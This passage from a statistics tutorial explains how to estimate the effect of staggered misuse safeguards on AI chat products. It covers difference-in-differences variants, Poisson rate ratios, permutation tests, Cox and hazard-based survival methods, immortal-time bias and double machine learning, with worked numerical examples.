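Other repairs keep a single regression but give it more coefficients. The economist Jeffrey Wooldridge's extended version estimates a separate effect for each cohort in each period. Faletto (2025), in *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions*, notes that so many coefficients can make the estimates very imprecise. He proposes a machine learning method that merges effects that appear equal in the data. The method helps only if many of the effects are equal or nearly equal.

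| Method | Comparison observations | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Not-yet-treated comparisons | Units that adopt later or never | Parallel trends from each cohort's adoption onwards |
| Imputation and two-stage regression | All observations without the safeguard | Parallel trends in every period, before and after adoption |
| Interaction-weighted regression | The never-treated or last-treated cohort | The same untreated change in all cohorts between any two periods |
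| Extended regression | All observations without the safeguard | Parallel trends and a correct linear model, including its covariates |

Analysts also sometimes build a separate dataset for each cohort and its untreated comparison units, then stack the datasets and run one regression. *Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (Wing, Freedman and Hollingsworth, 2024) showed that the basic version does not estimate any average causal effect, because it weights the trends of treated and comparison units differently, and that corrective weights solve the problem.

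### The 2025 comparison of methods

*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* tested four of these methods, one of them in two versions. The simulated data resembled a Hawaiian health insurer's staggered change in how it paid doctors. Each dataset covered five periods and had 500 to 5,000 people in 30, 50 or 100 clusters. Everyone in a cluster adopted at the same time, and every cluster adopted in period 3, 4 or 5. The effect was constant, delayed, or varied by cohort and period. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

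They then applied the methods to the insurer's real data on 144,523 members to see whether the new payments reduced yearly visits to primary care doctors. The middle column below gives the average estimate when the true effect is a constant 2, with 5,000 people in 100 clusters.

| Method | Average estimate (true effect 2) | Change in yearly visits, Hawaii (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Not-yet-treated, doubly robust | 2.00 | −0.16 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
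| Not-yet-treated, weighting only | 2.00 | −0.16 (−0.18 to −0.13) |
| Interaction-weighted | 1.96 | −0.17 (−0.30 to −0.05) |
| Two-stage | 1.93 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Extended regression | 2.00 | −0.15 (−0.15 to −0.14) |

A "doubly robust" method adjusts for covariates with two models and needs only one of them to be correct. The extended regression had the smallest errors in the simulations, but its intervals were much too narrow. With 30 clusters, its 95% intervals for group-time effects contained the true value only 60% to 85% of the time, probably because the software ignored clustering in its last step. The very narrow Hawaiian interval therefore deserves little trust. With few clusters, every method's intervals for the overall effect were too narrow.

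For studies with few clusters, the researchers recommend the doubly robust method for effects by cohort or time since adoption, and the interaction-weighted method for an overall average. They advise against the two-stage method because of its bias. But Gardner and colleagues found that the two-stage method was the most precise and had the best false-positive rates in their own simulations, which randomly assigned invented laws to American states in 42 years of wage data.

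A probable explanation is that the influence of the covariates changed over time in the 2025 data, while the two-stage model held it constant. That violates the method's parallel-trends assumption. The same could happen in a misuse study if, for instance, younger users became more likely to cause incidents during the year. A company can therefore learn more from the evaluation about which assumption to worry about than about which method is best in general.

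### Differences or ratios

The methods above measure effects as differences in rates. Suppose an untreated product falls from 10 to 8 incidents per 100,000 conversations while a treated one falls from 100 to 80. The safeguard's effect on the difference scale is (80 − 100) − (8 − 10) = −18 incidents per 100,000 conversations, but there is no effect on the ratio scale because both rates fell by 20%.

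Data from earlier periods help in choosing between the scales. If the treated product's incident rate had previously fallen from 125 to 100 while the untreated product's fell from 12.5 to 10, both had fallen by 20%, so the ratio scale is the sensible choice. The choice matters less when the comparison product starts at a similar rate to the treated one, because the two scales then give similar answers.

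The usual model for ratios is a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts. With Nᵢₜ incidents in Cᵢₜ conversations, it is

log E[Nᵢₜ] = log Cᵢₜ + αᵢ + γₜ + βDᵢₜ

The term log Cᵢₜ is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the number of conversations doubles the expected number of incidents. The safeguard multiplies the incident rate by e^β. For the two chat apps from January to May, that factor is (36/40) / (26/20) = 0.69, which is the 31% reduction found earlier.

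Researchers can also use the model to convert the percentage back into incidents. The northern chat app had 648 incidents from March to May, and without the filter it would have had 648 / 0.69, or about 936. On this scale the filter prevented 288 incidents, compared with 180 on the difference scale. A study should report both figures unless there is a good reason to prefer one scale.

An ordinary regression on the logarithm of each rate cannot include months without incidents, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression accepts zeros, and it gives valid rate ratios even when counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, provided that the model for the average is right and the standard errors account for the extra variation.

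Changing the scale does not solve the problem with staggered dates. In the example with the early and late products, a ratio comparison between periods 2 and 3 gives (90/100) / (70/90) = 1.16, an apparent 16% increase in incidents. The solution is again to estimate a separate β for each cohort and period, comparing only with units that don't yet have the safeguard.

### Few products and few dates

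The company may have millions of conversations, but they come from only four units. If a jailbreak spreads among users of the northern chat app, it affects thousands of that app's conversations at once. Treating the conversations as independent therefore makes the standard error far too small.

Analysts normally cluster the standard errors by product to allow for correlation between conversations within a product. Clustered standard errors are accurate only when there are many clusters, and even 30 were too few in the 2025 evaluation. They are especially inaccurate when only one product has the safeguard. The regression then fits that product's average change exactly, so a shock that hit the product at the same time is counted as part of the safeguard's effect and adds nothing to the standard error.

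A permutation test avoids these formulas. The analyst treats each unit in turn as the one that got the filter in March and calculates the effect each time. From winter to spring, the northern chat app gives −8, while the other three units give +2.7 (image tool, north), 0 (image tool, south) and +5.3 (chat app, south). The real effect is the largest of the four in absolute value, so the p-value is 1/4. That is the smallest p-value possible with four units, and reaching 0.05 this way takes at least 20. Shuffling all four dates among the four units gives 24 possible arrangements and a smallest p-value of about 0.04.

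Both versions assume that every arrangement was equally likely. That holds if the company drew the dates at random, but a company is more likely to start with the product that worries it most. Shaikh and Toulis (2019), in *Randomization Tests in Observational Studies with Staggered Adoption of Treatment*, deal with this by modelling the adoption dates. They use a Cox model, in which a unit's characteristics X raise or lower its hazard of adopting. The probability that unit i is the first to adopt is then

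exp(θXᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θXₖ)

where the sum covers all units and θ comes from the order in which they actually adopted. The test calculates the effect for each possible first adopter, as before. The p-value is the combined probability of the units whose result is at least as extreme as the real one. If the northern chat app had a 40% chance of going first, its p-value would be 0.40 instead of 0.25. An obvious first choice is weak evidence, however large the estimated effect.

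Shaikh and Toulis simulated safeguards with no effect to see how often each test would wrongly find one, which should have been 5% of the time. When a characteristic influenced both the outcome and the adoption date, the equal-chance test gave false positives in 14% to 21% of runs. The modelled test stayed between 4.4% and 5% in the same runs. But it often missed real effects. It detected an effect two and a half times the size of the random noise in at most 24% of runs with 25 units and at most 59% with 100 units.

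The modelled test also depends on a correct adoption model. When the simulated adoption dates followed a different pattern from the one it assumed, its false positive rate reached 18% in the worst cases, no better than the equal-chance test. Removing the characteristic's estimated influence on the outcome before testing brought the rate back to 5% or less.

They also reanalysed Proposition 99, California's 1989 tobacco-control programme, using data from 39 states. California had the most extreme result, so the equal-chance test gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. The adoption model puts California's chance of being first at 4.4%, which raises the p-value to 0.044. This p-value stayed below 0.10 in all of the more than 30,000 variations of the analysis, and below 0.05 in the vast majority.

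No two of those states adopted in the same month, and the method requires that ties be very unlikely. Software rollouts often break this condition. If the company had switched on the filter for both northern products on 1 March, there would be no single first adopter, and the test would not apply without modification.

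## Comparing the time to a first incident

A company that follows accounts could apply difference-in-differences to the share of accounts that have ever had an incident. The answer would usually be wrong, because these shares do not move in parallel even when nothing changes. Suppose northern accounts have a constant hazard of 0.10 a month and southern accounts 0.05, with no filter anywhere. After t months, a fraction e^(−0.10t) of the northern accounts and e^(−0.05t) of the southern ones are still incident-free. The shares that have had an incident are therefore:

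| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.451 | 0.699 | 0.909 |
| South | 0.259 | 0.451 | 0.699 |
| Gap | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.210 |

If the north gets a useless filter at month 6 and the company compares the regions again at month 12, the gap has grown by about 0.06, so the filter seems to cause incidents. If the same filter arrives at month 12 and the company waits until month 24, the gap has shrunk by about 0.04, so the filter seems to prevent them. This happens because northern accounts have their first incidents sooner, so later few of them remain to have one and the south catches up.

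The problem remains when incidents are rare. With hazards of 0.002 and 0.001, the shares are about 1.2% and 0.6% at month 6, then 2.4% and 1.2% at month 12. The gap doubles, so a filter for the riskier group looks harmful unless it prevents enough incidents to offset the increase.

Deaner and Ku explain in *Causal Duration Analysis with Diff-in-Diff* what parallel trends would require. Suppose 80% of one group of unemployed people and 60% of another have found jobs. For the gap to stay at 20 points, the second group can never pass 80%, and people still out of work in the first group must find jobs at twice the rate of those in the second. Once the shares reach 90% and 70%, they must find jobs at three times the rate. There is no reason to expect job-finding rates to follow this pattern.

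### Difference-in-differences on hazards

Deaner and Ku keep the subtraction but apply it to hazards. They measure the total hazard between two dates by the rise in the negative logarithm of survival. Let Aₜ be this logarithm, −ln(1 − share with an incident by date t), in the group that gets the safeguard, and let Bₜ be the same quantity in the comparison group. Suppose there are three equally spaced dates and the safeguard arrives just after date 2.

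The analyst then chooses an assumption about what would have happened without the safeguard. Under "common dynamics", the two groups' hazards would have risen or fallen by the same amount. The value of A at date 3 without the safeguard, written A₃*, is then

A₃* = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) + (B₃ − B₂) − (B₂ − B₁)

Under proportional hazards, the two hazards would have changed by the same percentage:

A₃* = A₂ + (A₂ − A₁) × (B₃ − B₂) / (B₂ − B₁)

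Either way, the expected share with an incident is 1 − e^(−A₃*), and the effect is the actual share minus that.

In the example below, the north gets a filter at month 12, and misuse rises everywhere soon afterwards.

| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, share with an incident | 45.1% | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| South, share with an incident | 25.9% | 45.1% | 61.7% |
| North, −ln(1 − share) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.68 |
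| South, −ln(1 − share) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Between months 12 and 18 the southern total hazard was 0.36, up from 0.30 in the six months before. Under common dynamics, the northern figure of 0.60 rises by the same 0.06, so A₃* = 1.20 + 0.66 = 1.86 and the expected share is 84.4%. Under proportional hazards, it rises by the same 20%, so A₃* = 1.20 + 0.72 = 1.92 and the expected share is 85.3%. The filter therefore kept about 3 or 4 accounts in every 100 from having an incident by month 18. Ordinary difference-in-differences on the shares gives a reduction of about 5 in every 100. The north's total hazard after the filter was 0.48 instead of 0.66 or 0.72, a cut of 27% or 33%.

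For misuse, proportional hazards is often the safer choice. Deaner and Ku warn that when hazards are close to zero and differ a lot between groups, common dynamics can imply a negative hazard, which is impossible. If the southern hazard fell from 0.05 to 0.03 and the northern one started at 0.01, common dynamics would predict a northern hazard of −0.01.

The method needs two dates before the safeguard, one more than ordinary difference-in-differences, because A₂ − A₁ is the only evidence of the treated group's initial risk. One earlier date is enough if both groups have the same hazard, because their cumulative hazards then rise in parallel. The accounts must also be a fixed set that existed at the first date. If some close during the study, the analyst has to estimate survival from the monthly risk sets, as in the earlier example of ten accounts.

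With more than two earlier dates, the company can test the assumption. For each group, it calculates the average hazard up to each date by dividing the rise in cumulative hazard since the first date by the time elapsed. Until the safeguard arrives, the difference between the groups' average hazards should stay constant under common dynamics, and their ratio should stay constant under proportional hazards. Deaner and Ku resample whole individual histories to draw a confidence band covering all the dates at once, and reject the assumption if the band excludes "no change" at any date. In their application to longer unemployment benefits in Austria, the test gave a p-value of 0.643. Passing the test is reassuring only if the data could have revealed a violation of the assumption.

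When cohorts adopt the safeguard at different times, the analyst uses the same logic for one cohort at a time, taking the change in average hazard among cohorts that still lack the safeguard and applying it to the cohort that has it. Small cohorts add bias as well as noise, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of the average. Suppose the expected share of accounts with an incident is 50%, but the cohort is so small that the observed share is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The negative logs of survival are then 0.36 and 1.20, which average 0.78 instead of the correct 0.69. Deaner and Ku advise giving small cohorts little weight, and using another method if all the cohorts are small.

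When no single group is a good comparison, several can be combined. *Synthetic Survival Control* (2025) estimates what a unit's hazard would have been without the treatment as a weighted combination of other units' hazards. It applies this method to cancer therapies that reached different countries at different times.

### Switching the safeguard on during follow-up

The Cox model, which Shaikh and Toulis applied to adoption dates, can also describe the time to a first incident when every account has its own adoption date. Write W(t) for an indicator that is 0 until an account gets the filter and 1 afterwards, and X for its other characteristics. The hazard is

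h(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(βW(t) + γX)

λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can take any shape over time, and e^β is the hazard ratio. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, compare the estimation to a lottery. Each incident is a draw among the accounts in the risk set, and each account holds tickets in proportion to its hazard at that moment. The baseline hazard multiplies everyone's tickets equally, so it cancels.

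Suppose five otherwise identical accounts adopt the filter at different times, and three of them have an incident. Let θ be the hazard ratio. When an incident occurs, an account with the filter is θ times as likely to be the one that had it as an account without the filter.

| Incident | At risk without the filter | At risk with the filter | Account that had the incident | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
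| 1 | 4 | 1 | Without | 1 / (4 + θ) |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | With | θ / (2 + 2θ) |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Without | 1 / (1 + 2θ) |

One account adopted the filter between the first and second incidents, and another between the second and third. The product of the three probabilities is the partial likelihood. It is largest at θ ≈ 0.55, so the estimate is that the filter cuts the hazard by 45%. (Five accounts are far too few to trust this.)

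The analyst splits each account's history into two rows, one before adoption and one after. Therneau and colleagues give the rule that "you cannot look into the future", meaning that a row may only contain information available when it begins. They also rerun their analyses after delaying key variables by one or two weeks. For example, if a company restricts an account while reviewers are still confirming an incident, the restriction may be dated before the incident and seem to cause it. Delaying the restriction variable slightly can reveal this error.

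The analyst must also choose whether to measure time by calendar date or by account age. With calendar dates, the model compares accounts on the same date, so anything that raises everyone's misuse by the same percentage cancels out. With account age, the model compares accounts of the same age on different dates. A jailbreak that spread in April could then look like an effect of a filter introduced in March, unless the model also adjusts for calendar time.

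### Immortal time at Stanford

The best-known mistake with adoption dates comes from medicine. From the late 1960s, patients in Stanford's heart transplant programme waited for a donor heart, some for days and others for more than a year. Early comparisons suggested that transplants greatly improved survival. But patients had to survive the wait to receive one, so anyone who died while waiting was counted as untreated.

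Meng and Bojinov (2026), in *Time-Varying Causal Survival Learning under Staggered Adoption*, reanalysed 103 of these patients, 69 of whom received a transplant. When they labelled recipients as treated from the day they joined the programme, the hazard ratio for death was 0.19 for a patient of average age who joined in an average year. When they labelled recipients as treated only from the transplant date, it was 1.02, with a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 1.93. The apparent 81% reduction disappeared, though the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. They also simulated 500 similar datasets with a true hazard ratio of 1.02, and the 95% interval from the mislabelled analysis never contained the true value.

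The same thing can happen with an optional safeguard. Suppose a company has 2,000 accounts, and half of them will turn on a useless filter after six months if they have had no incident by then. In each half-year, 20% of the incident-free accounts have a first incident. Among the 1,000 future adopters, 200 have an incident too early to adopt, 800 turn on the filter, and 160 of those have an incident afterwards. The other 1,000 accounts have 200 incidents and then 160. The table gives incidents per half-year at risk under three ways of handling the adopters' waiting time:

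| Waiting time of the 800 adopters | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as treated | 160 / 1,600 = 10% | 560 / 2,000 = 28% |
| Left out | 160 / 800 = 20% | 560 / 2,000 = 28% |
| Counted as untreated | 160 / 800 = 20% | 560 / 2,800 = 20% |

Only the last row shows that the filter has no effect. Excluding the waiting time still makes the untreated rate too high, because it discards months in which untreated accounts had no incidents. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* also warns that exclusion does not fully remove the bias and that competing events (here, account bans) can make it worse.

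Landmark analysis is a simpler alternative to the Cox model. The analyst picks a date, called the landmark, groups the accounts still incident-free on that date by whether they have the filter, and counts only later incidents. With a landmark at month 6 in this example, 160 of the 800 accounts in each group have a later incident. But this method ignores incidents before the landmark and treats accounts that adopt the filter afterward as untreated.

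A regional rollout creates a different problem. If the filter arrived in July but the company labels the whole region as treated from January, no account has to stay incident-free to get the label, but the treated period includes six months when the filter could not have helped. If the filter halved second-half incidents from 160 to 80 per 1,000 accounts, the yearly total would fall from 360 to 280, and a 50% reduction would look like 22%.

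### When the hazard ratio is causal

Even with correct coding, a hazard ratio needs further assumptions to be interpreted as causal. Meng and Bojinov list them for a treatment that starts once and then stays on. The first five rows below are their numbered assumptions, and the last two come from their statistical model.

| Assumption | Meaning for a filter | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No interference, and a single version of the treatment | Other accounts' adoption dates do not affect this one, and everyone gets the same filter | Users share workarounds, or the company updates the filter |
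| Unconfounded adoption dates | Among accounts with the same covariates, the adoption date is unrelated to how soon they would have an incident | The company starts with the accounts that worry it most |
| Overlap | At every time studied, similar accounts exist with and without the filter | A whole region adopts on one day |
| No anticipation | A future filter does not change the hazard today | Users rush to misuse the product first |
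| Invariance to adoption history | The hazard depends on whether an account has the filter, not on how long it has had it | Users learn to evade it |
| Proportional hazards | The filter multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout follow-up | A new jailbreak weakens the filter halfway through |
| Uninformative censoring | Accounts that leave have the same risk as similar accounts that stay | Frustrated attackers close their accounts |

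The factor can differ between kinds of account, such as new and old ones, but not over time. To adjust for many covariates, the estimator uses an event propensity, which is the probability that an account already had the filter, among similar accounts that have an incident at a given moment.

A Cox model requires unconfounded adoption dates, while Deaner and Ku's method requires parallel trends. Suppose the northern hazard is 0.10 and the southern 0.05, and a filter halves the northern hazard. A Cox model would compare 0.05 with 0.05 and estimate no effect, unless it included a covariate that explained the original gap. Deaner and Ku's method would estimate the full reduction because it lets the groups start at different levels.

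Adding region as a covariate to the Cox model would adjust for the difference in levels, but then overlap fails. On a calendar clock, every northern account has the filter from 1 March and no southern account does, so there are no similar accounts with and without the filter to compare. Meng and Bojinov's assumptions therefore suit rollouts in which similar accounts get the filter on different dates, ideally at random. For a rollout by region, assumptions about changes in hazards are usually easier to defend.

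### Attackers who adapt

The assumption that an effect neither grows nor fades is hard to believe for a misuse filter. Suppose the hazard without the filter is always 0.10 a month. The filter cuts it to 0.04 for two months, until users find a workaround, after which the filter does nothing. With two large groups of equal size, one of which gets the filter on the first day, the Cox estimate depends on when the study ends:

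| Length of study | Cox hazard ratio | With an incident, no filter | With an incident, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.40 | 18% | 8% |
| 6 months | 0.76 | 45% | 38% |
| 12 months | 0.85 | 70% | 66% |

A company that reported a single hazard ratio of 0.76 would misdescribe the filter, which cut the hazard by 60% at first and then had no effect.

Effects can also reverse over time. *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than 40,000 dialysis patients on a waiting list for a kidney. A transplant multiplied the hazard of death by 2.8 in the first weeks but by 0.3 after a year or more. A single average would have hidden both the danger of the operation and its later benefit.

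Meng and Bojinov acknowledge this limit and leave effects that change over time to future work. Until then, they say, analysts should treat a single ratio for such effects as a working summary. A simple improvement is to estimate separate ratios for, say, the first month after adoption, the next two months and all later months. Therneau and colleagues describe this kind of step function for ordinary follow-up time, but the analyst can define the steps by time since adoption instead. Each step needs enough incidents of its own. If a workaround becomes public on a known date, the steps should be defined by calendar date, because cohorts that adopt after that date get a filter that attackers can already beat.

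### Who remains in the risk set

A hazard ratio can change over time even when the filter's effect on every account stays the same. Suppose half of all accounts have a hazard of 0.20 a month and the other half have a hazard of 0.02, and nobody can tell which are which. The company randomly divides the accounts into two groups and gives one group a filter that permanently halves each account's hazard.

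| | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of those remaining, no filter | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| High-risk share of those remaining, filter | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| Hazard, no filter | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| Hazard, filter | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.033 |
| Hazard ratio | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Accounts with an incident, no filter | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Accounts with an incident, filter | 0% | 25% | 41% |

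The filter appears to become less effective over time, even though it works as well in month 12 as on the first day. High-risk accounts without the filter have their first incident sooner and leave the risk set, so the accounts that remain in the filtered group are riskier on average than those that remain in the unfiltered group. Bans can also make one group riskier than the other if they remove high-risk accounts faster from one group.

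Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, show that the hazard ratio can also fall over time. In their hypothetical trial, a treatment halves a hazard of 0.05 in one half of the patients and does nothing for the other half, whose hazard is 0.10. The overall ratio starts at 0.83 and then falls because the patients the treatment does not help die sooner. A filter that stops casual users but not determined ones would likewise seem to become more effective over time.

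Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Dumas and Stensrud consider it a serious flaw in hazard ratios. Abrahamowicz and colleagues simulated trials with a hidden risk factor and found large errors only under extreme conditions. When fewer than 15% of participants had an event, the yearly estimates of the log hazard ratio were at most 18% too close to zero, even if the hidden factor multiplied the hazard by ten. They add that when the ratio drifts, real changes in the effect are often a better explanation.

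Rare incidents don't guarantee a stable ratio if a few accounts cause most of them. Most accounts never have an incident, which seems to put misuse on the safe side of that line, but their simulations stop at a 25-fold difference in risk. They note that real epidemiological studies almost never report differences of even 15-fold, but misuse could be far more concentrated than disease. Suppose 2% of accounts belong to determined attackers with a hazard of 0.5 a month, while the other 98% have a hazard of 0.001. A filter that halves both hazards starts with a ratio of 0.50, but by month 6 the ratio is about 1.08, which makes the filter look slightly harmful even though only 2.5% of unfiltered accounts have had an incident by then.

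Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival at a fixed date instead. This comparison includes every account that started, so it does not depend on which accounts remain. In the two-type example, the filter lowers the share of accounts with an incident by about 15 percentage points by month 6 and again by month 12. A company can also use the difference in shares to calculate how many accounts the filter kept from having an incident, which it cannot do from a ratio alone.

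Survival curves still need care when accounts open at different times. In a study from January to June, only accounts that opened in January are observed for the full six months. If a workaround spreads in May, it reaches those accounts in their fifth month and accounts that opened in May in their first. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (2026) explains that an ordinary survival curve estimates later hazards only from early entrants, who may not represent everyone. Comparing accounts that opened in the same month avoids mixing early and late entrants.

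Selection also threatens comparisons of the same accounts before and after a safeguard, because the riskiest have already left the risk set by the time it arrives. *Policy Discontinuity and Duration Outcomes* (van den Berg, Bozio and Costa Dias, 2018) offers a remedy. A company could compare accounts that were six months old and incident-free when the filter arrived with accounts that had reached six months without an incident before then. Both groups went through the same selection, as long as they were alike when they opened and nobody anticipated the filter. The method works best for immediate effects, because later hazards also depend on which accounts the filter kept in the risk set.

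Deaner and Ku's approach gives a difference in shares, but its assumptions are about group hazards, which selection can change. In the two-type example without any filter, the hazard would fall by 0.044 over six months in a region where half the accounts are high-risk, and by 0.027 in a region where a quarter are. The common dynamics assumption would therefore fail even if nobody's behaviour changed. The ratio of the two regions' hazards would stay near 1.7 over those six months but drop to about 1.4 by month 12, so the proportional hazards assumption would hold for longer before it also failed.

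### Accounts with several incidents

An analysis of first incidents leaves out any later incidents from the same account. The analyst can include them by returning the account to the risk set after each incident and starting a new row of data. Therneau and colleagues demonstrate this with a trial of 128 patients who had a rare immune disorder, including one who had seven serious infections. The treatment's hazard ratio for infections was 0.34. Allowing for clustering within patients raised the standard error of the log hazard ratio from 0.26 to 0.31. The correction could be much larger for misuse, because a persistent attacker may cause dozens of incidents.

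Counting only first incidents instead of all incidents can change the conclusion. For the filter described earlier, which stops 80 casual users but not the 20 persistent ones, the hazard ratio for a first incident is about 0.2, while the ratio for total incidents is 0.8.

Analysts sometimes adjust for the number of incidents an account has already had, since past misuse predicts future misuse. Adjusting for incidents from before the account got the filter is safe, but adjusting for later ones can hide part of the filter's benefit, because the filter can prevent a third incident by preventing the second.

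The analyst must also decide how to handle banned accounts. Treating them as censored gives an estimate of how many incidents there would be if nobody were banned, but it assumes that banned users are no riskier than similar users who stayed, which is rarely true. The analyst can instead calculate the average number of incidents per original account by a fixed date, counting zero for every month after a ban. This measures the filter's effect under the company's actual ban policy, so the result may not apply to a company that bans fewer people.

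## Adjusting for differences between units with double machine learning

Suppose the company now rolls out its filter account by account. It starts with accounts that use its most capable model, then moves on to those of heavy users, English speakers and people with past incidents. Accounts that get the filter early differ from those that get it late in ways that also affect how often misuse occurs. A fair comparison has to adjust for these covariates.

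With one or two covariates, the company could compare accounts within each combination of values, but the number of combinations grows quickly as covariates are added. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) re-examines data on 656 American households in which eight control variables gave 3,072 combinations. Machine learning models, such as random forests, can learn which differences matter without a separate estimate for each combination. But a model that predicts incidents well can still give a badly biased estimate of the filter's effect.

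### Why a good prediction can bias the effect

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, explain the problem with a partially linear regression:

Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

Y is an account's number of incidents, D is 1 if the account has the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and X is the account's covariates. θ is the filter's effect on incidents. g(X) is the expected number of incidents without the filter, and m(X) is the probability of having the filter. U is the part of Y that the filter and covariates don't explain, and V is the part of D that the covariates don't explain. Both average zero for any given X. g and m are called nuisance functions because the company needs them only to estimate θ.

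An obvious method is to predict g with machine learning, subtract the prediction from each account's outcome, and average the remainder over the accounts with the filter. In the example below, heavy and light users are equally common, and the filter prevents 5 incidents per 1,000 accounts each month in both groups.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the filter | 80% | 20% |
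| Incidents without the filter | 50 | 10 |
| Incidents with the filter | 45 | 5 |
| Predicted incidents without the filter | 46 | 14 |

The predictions are too close to the average of 30 because of regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to noise at the cost of some bias. Heavy users make up 80% of the accounts with the filter, so the estimate is

0.8 × (45 − 46) + 0.2 × (5 − 14) = −2.6

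The estimate is only slightly more than half of the true effect of −5. The model underestimates the risk of heavy users, who are also the most likely to have the filter, so it wrongly attributes some of the incidents caused by heavy use to the filter.

More data may not make the confidence interval reliable. Sixteen times as many accounts would cut the standard error to a quarter, but a flexible model's prediction error might only halve. The resulting bias would then double relative to the standard error, and the narrower interval would be more likely to miss the true effect.

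### Neyman orthogonality

The solution is to predict who has the filter as well, which is why the method is called "double" machine learning. The analyst subtracts the predicted probability of having the filter from each account's actual status. A heavy user with the filter gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and one without it gets −0.8. If V̂ is this residual and ĝ the predicted number of incidents, the estimate is

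θ̂ = Σ V̂(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ V̂D

With the correct probabilities, this gives exactly −5 in the example, even though the incident predictions are as poor as before. The residuals average zero among heavy users and among light users, so an error that affects everyone in either group equally cancels out.

Suppose the probabilities are also slightly wrong, at 77% and 23%. The estimate is then −4.3. Its error comes from the product of the two models' errors:

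(0.03 × 4) / 0.169 = 0.71

The denominator is the average of V̂D. Halving both models' errors would cut this bias to a quarter of its size, about 0.18, but would only halve the simple method's bias, from 2.4 to 1.2.

This insensitivity to small errors is called Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Let ψ be an account's contribution to the estimating equation, here (Y − θD − g(X))(D − m(X)), which averages zero at the true θ. Let η stand for the true nuisance functions and η̃ for any wrong version of them. Orthogonality means that

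∂/∂r E[ψ(θ, η + r(η̃ − η))] = 0 at r = 0

Small errors in g and m do not change the average of ψ, to a first approximation. An error Δg(X) in g changes the average by −E[Δg(X)(D − m(X))], which is zero because D − m(X) averages zero for every X. An error Δm(X) in m changes it by −E[Δm(X)U], which is zero because U also averages zero for every X. The simple method multiplies by D instead of D − m(X), so the same error in g changes its average by −E[Δg(X)D], which is generally not zero.

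A common variant predicts Y from X alone, then regresses the outcome residuals on the filter residuals. This avoids having to separate g from the filter's effect before θ is known.

The usual confidence intervals are valid if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2) for n accounts. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method achieves this rate for an arbitrary function of many covariates. The function needs some simplifying structure, such as having only a few covariates that matter. Many of the theoretical guarantees also do not cover software run with its default settings.

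### Cross-fitting

Overfitting can bias the estimated effect even with orthogonality. Suppose a model trained on all the accounts partly memorises them, so that each prediction moves 10% of the way from the correct value towards the account's own outcome. Every remainder Y − ĝ(X) then shrinks by 10%, which shrinks the estimated effect from −5 to −4.5.

Cross-fitting avoids this by never using an account's own data to make its predictions:

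1. Randomly divide the accounts into, say, five groups, keeping all of an account's records together.
2. Set one group aside and train both models on the other four.
3. Use these models to calculate residuals for the group that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn.
5. Pool the residuals and solve a single equation for θ.

Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five groups usually worked better than two, because each model then has more data to learn from. The random division can affect the estimate in small samples, so Ahrens and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure with different divisions and reporting the median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between divisions.

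### Doubly robust difference-in-differences

The partially linear model compares levels of misuse, so the covariates have to account for every difference between early and late accounts that affects misuse. Difference-in-differences requires only that misuse would have changed in the same way for accounts with the same covariates if there had been no filter.

In this example, 1,000 accounts got the filter in March and another 1,000 still lacked it in May. Each change is the difference in monthly incidents per 1,000 accounts between February and May.

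| | March cohort | Still without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with past incidents | 800 | 200 |
| Their change | +4 | +10 |
| Accounts without past incidents | 200 | 800 |
| Their change | −4 | +2 |

The filter's effect is −6 for both kinds of account. But the March cohort's average change is +2.4 and the comparison group's is +3.6, so plain difference-in-differences gives −1.2. This estimate differs from −6 because the groups contain different mixes of accounts.

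*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes two ways to correct this. Outcome regression predicts how much the March cohort would have changed without the filter, here 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and subtracts that from the actual change of 2.4. Inverse probability weighting reweights the comparison accounts to match the cohort's mix. Each comparison account gets a weight proportional to q(X) / (1 − q(X)), where q(X) is the probability that an account with characteristics X belongs to the March cohort. This ratio is 4 for accounts with past incidents and 0.25 for the others. Both methods estimate an effect of −6.

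Sant'Anna and Zhao (2018), in *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, combine the two. For cohort g in period t, their formula becomes

ATT(g, t) = E[(w₁ − w₀)(Δ − μ(X))]

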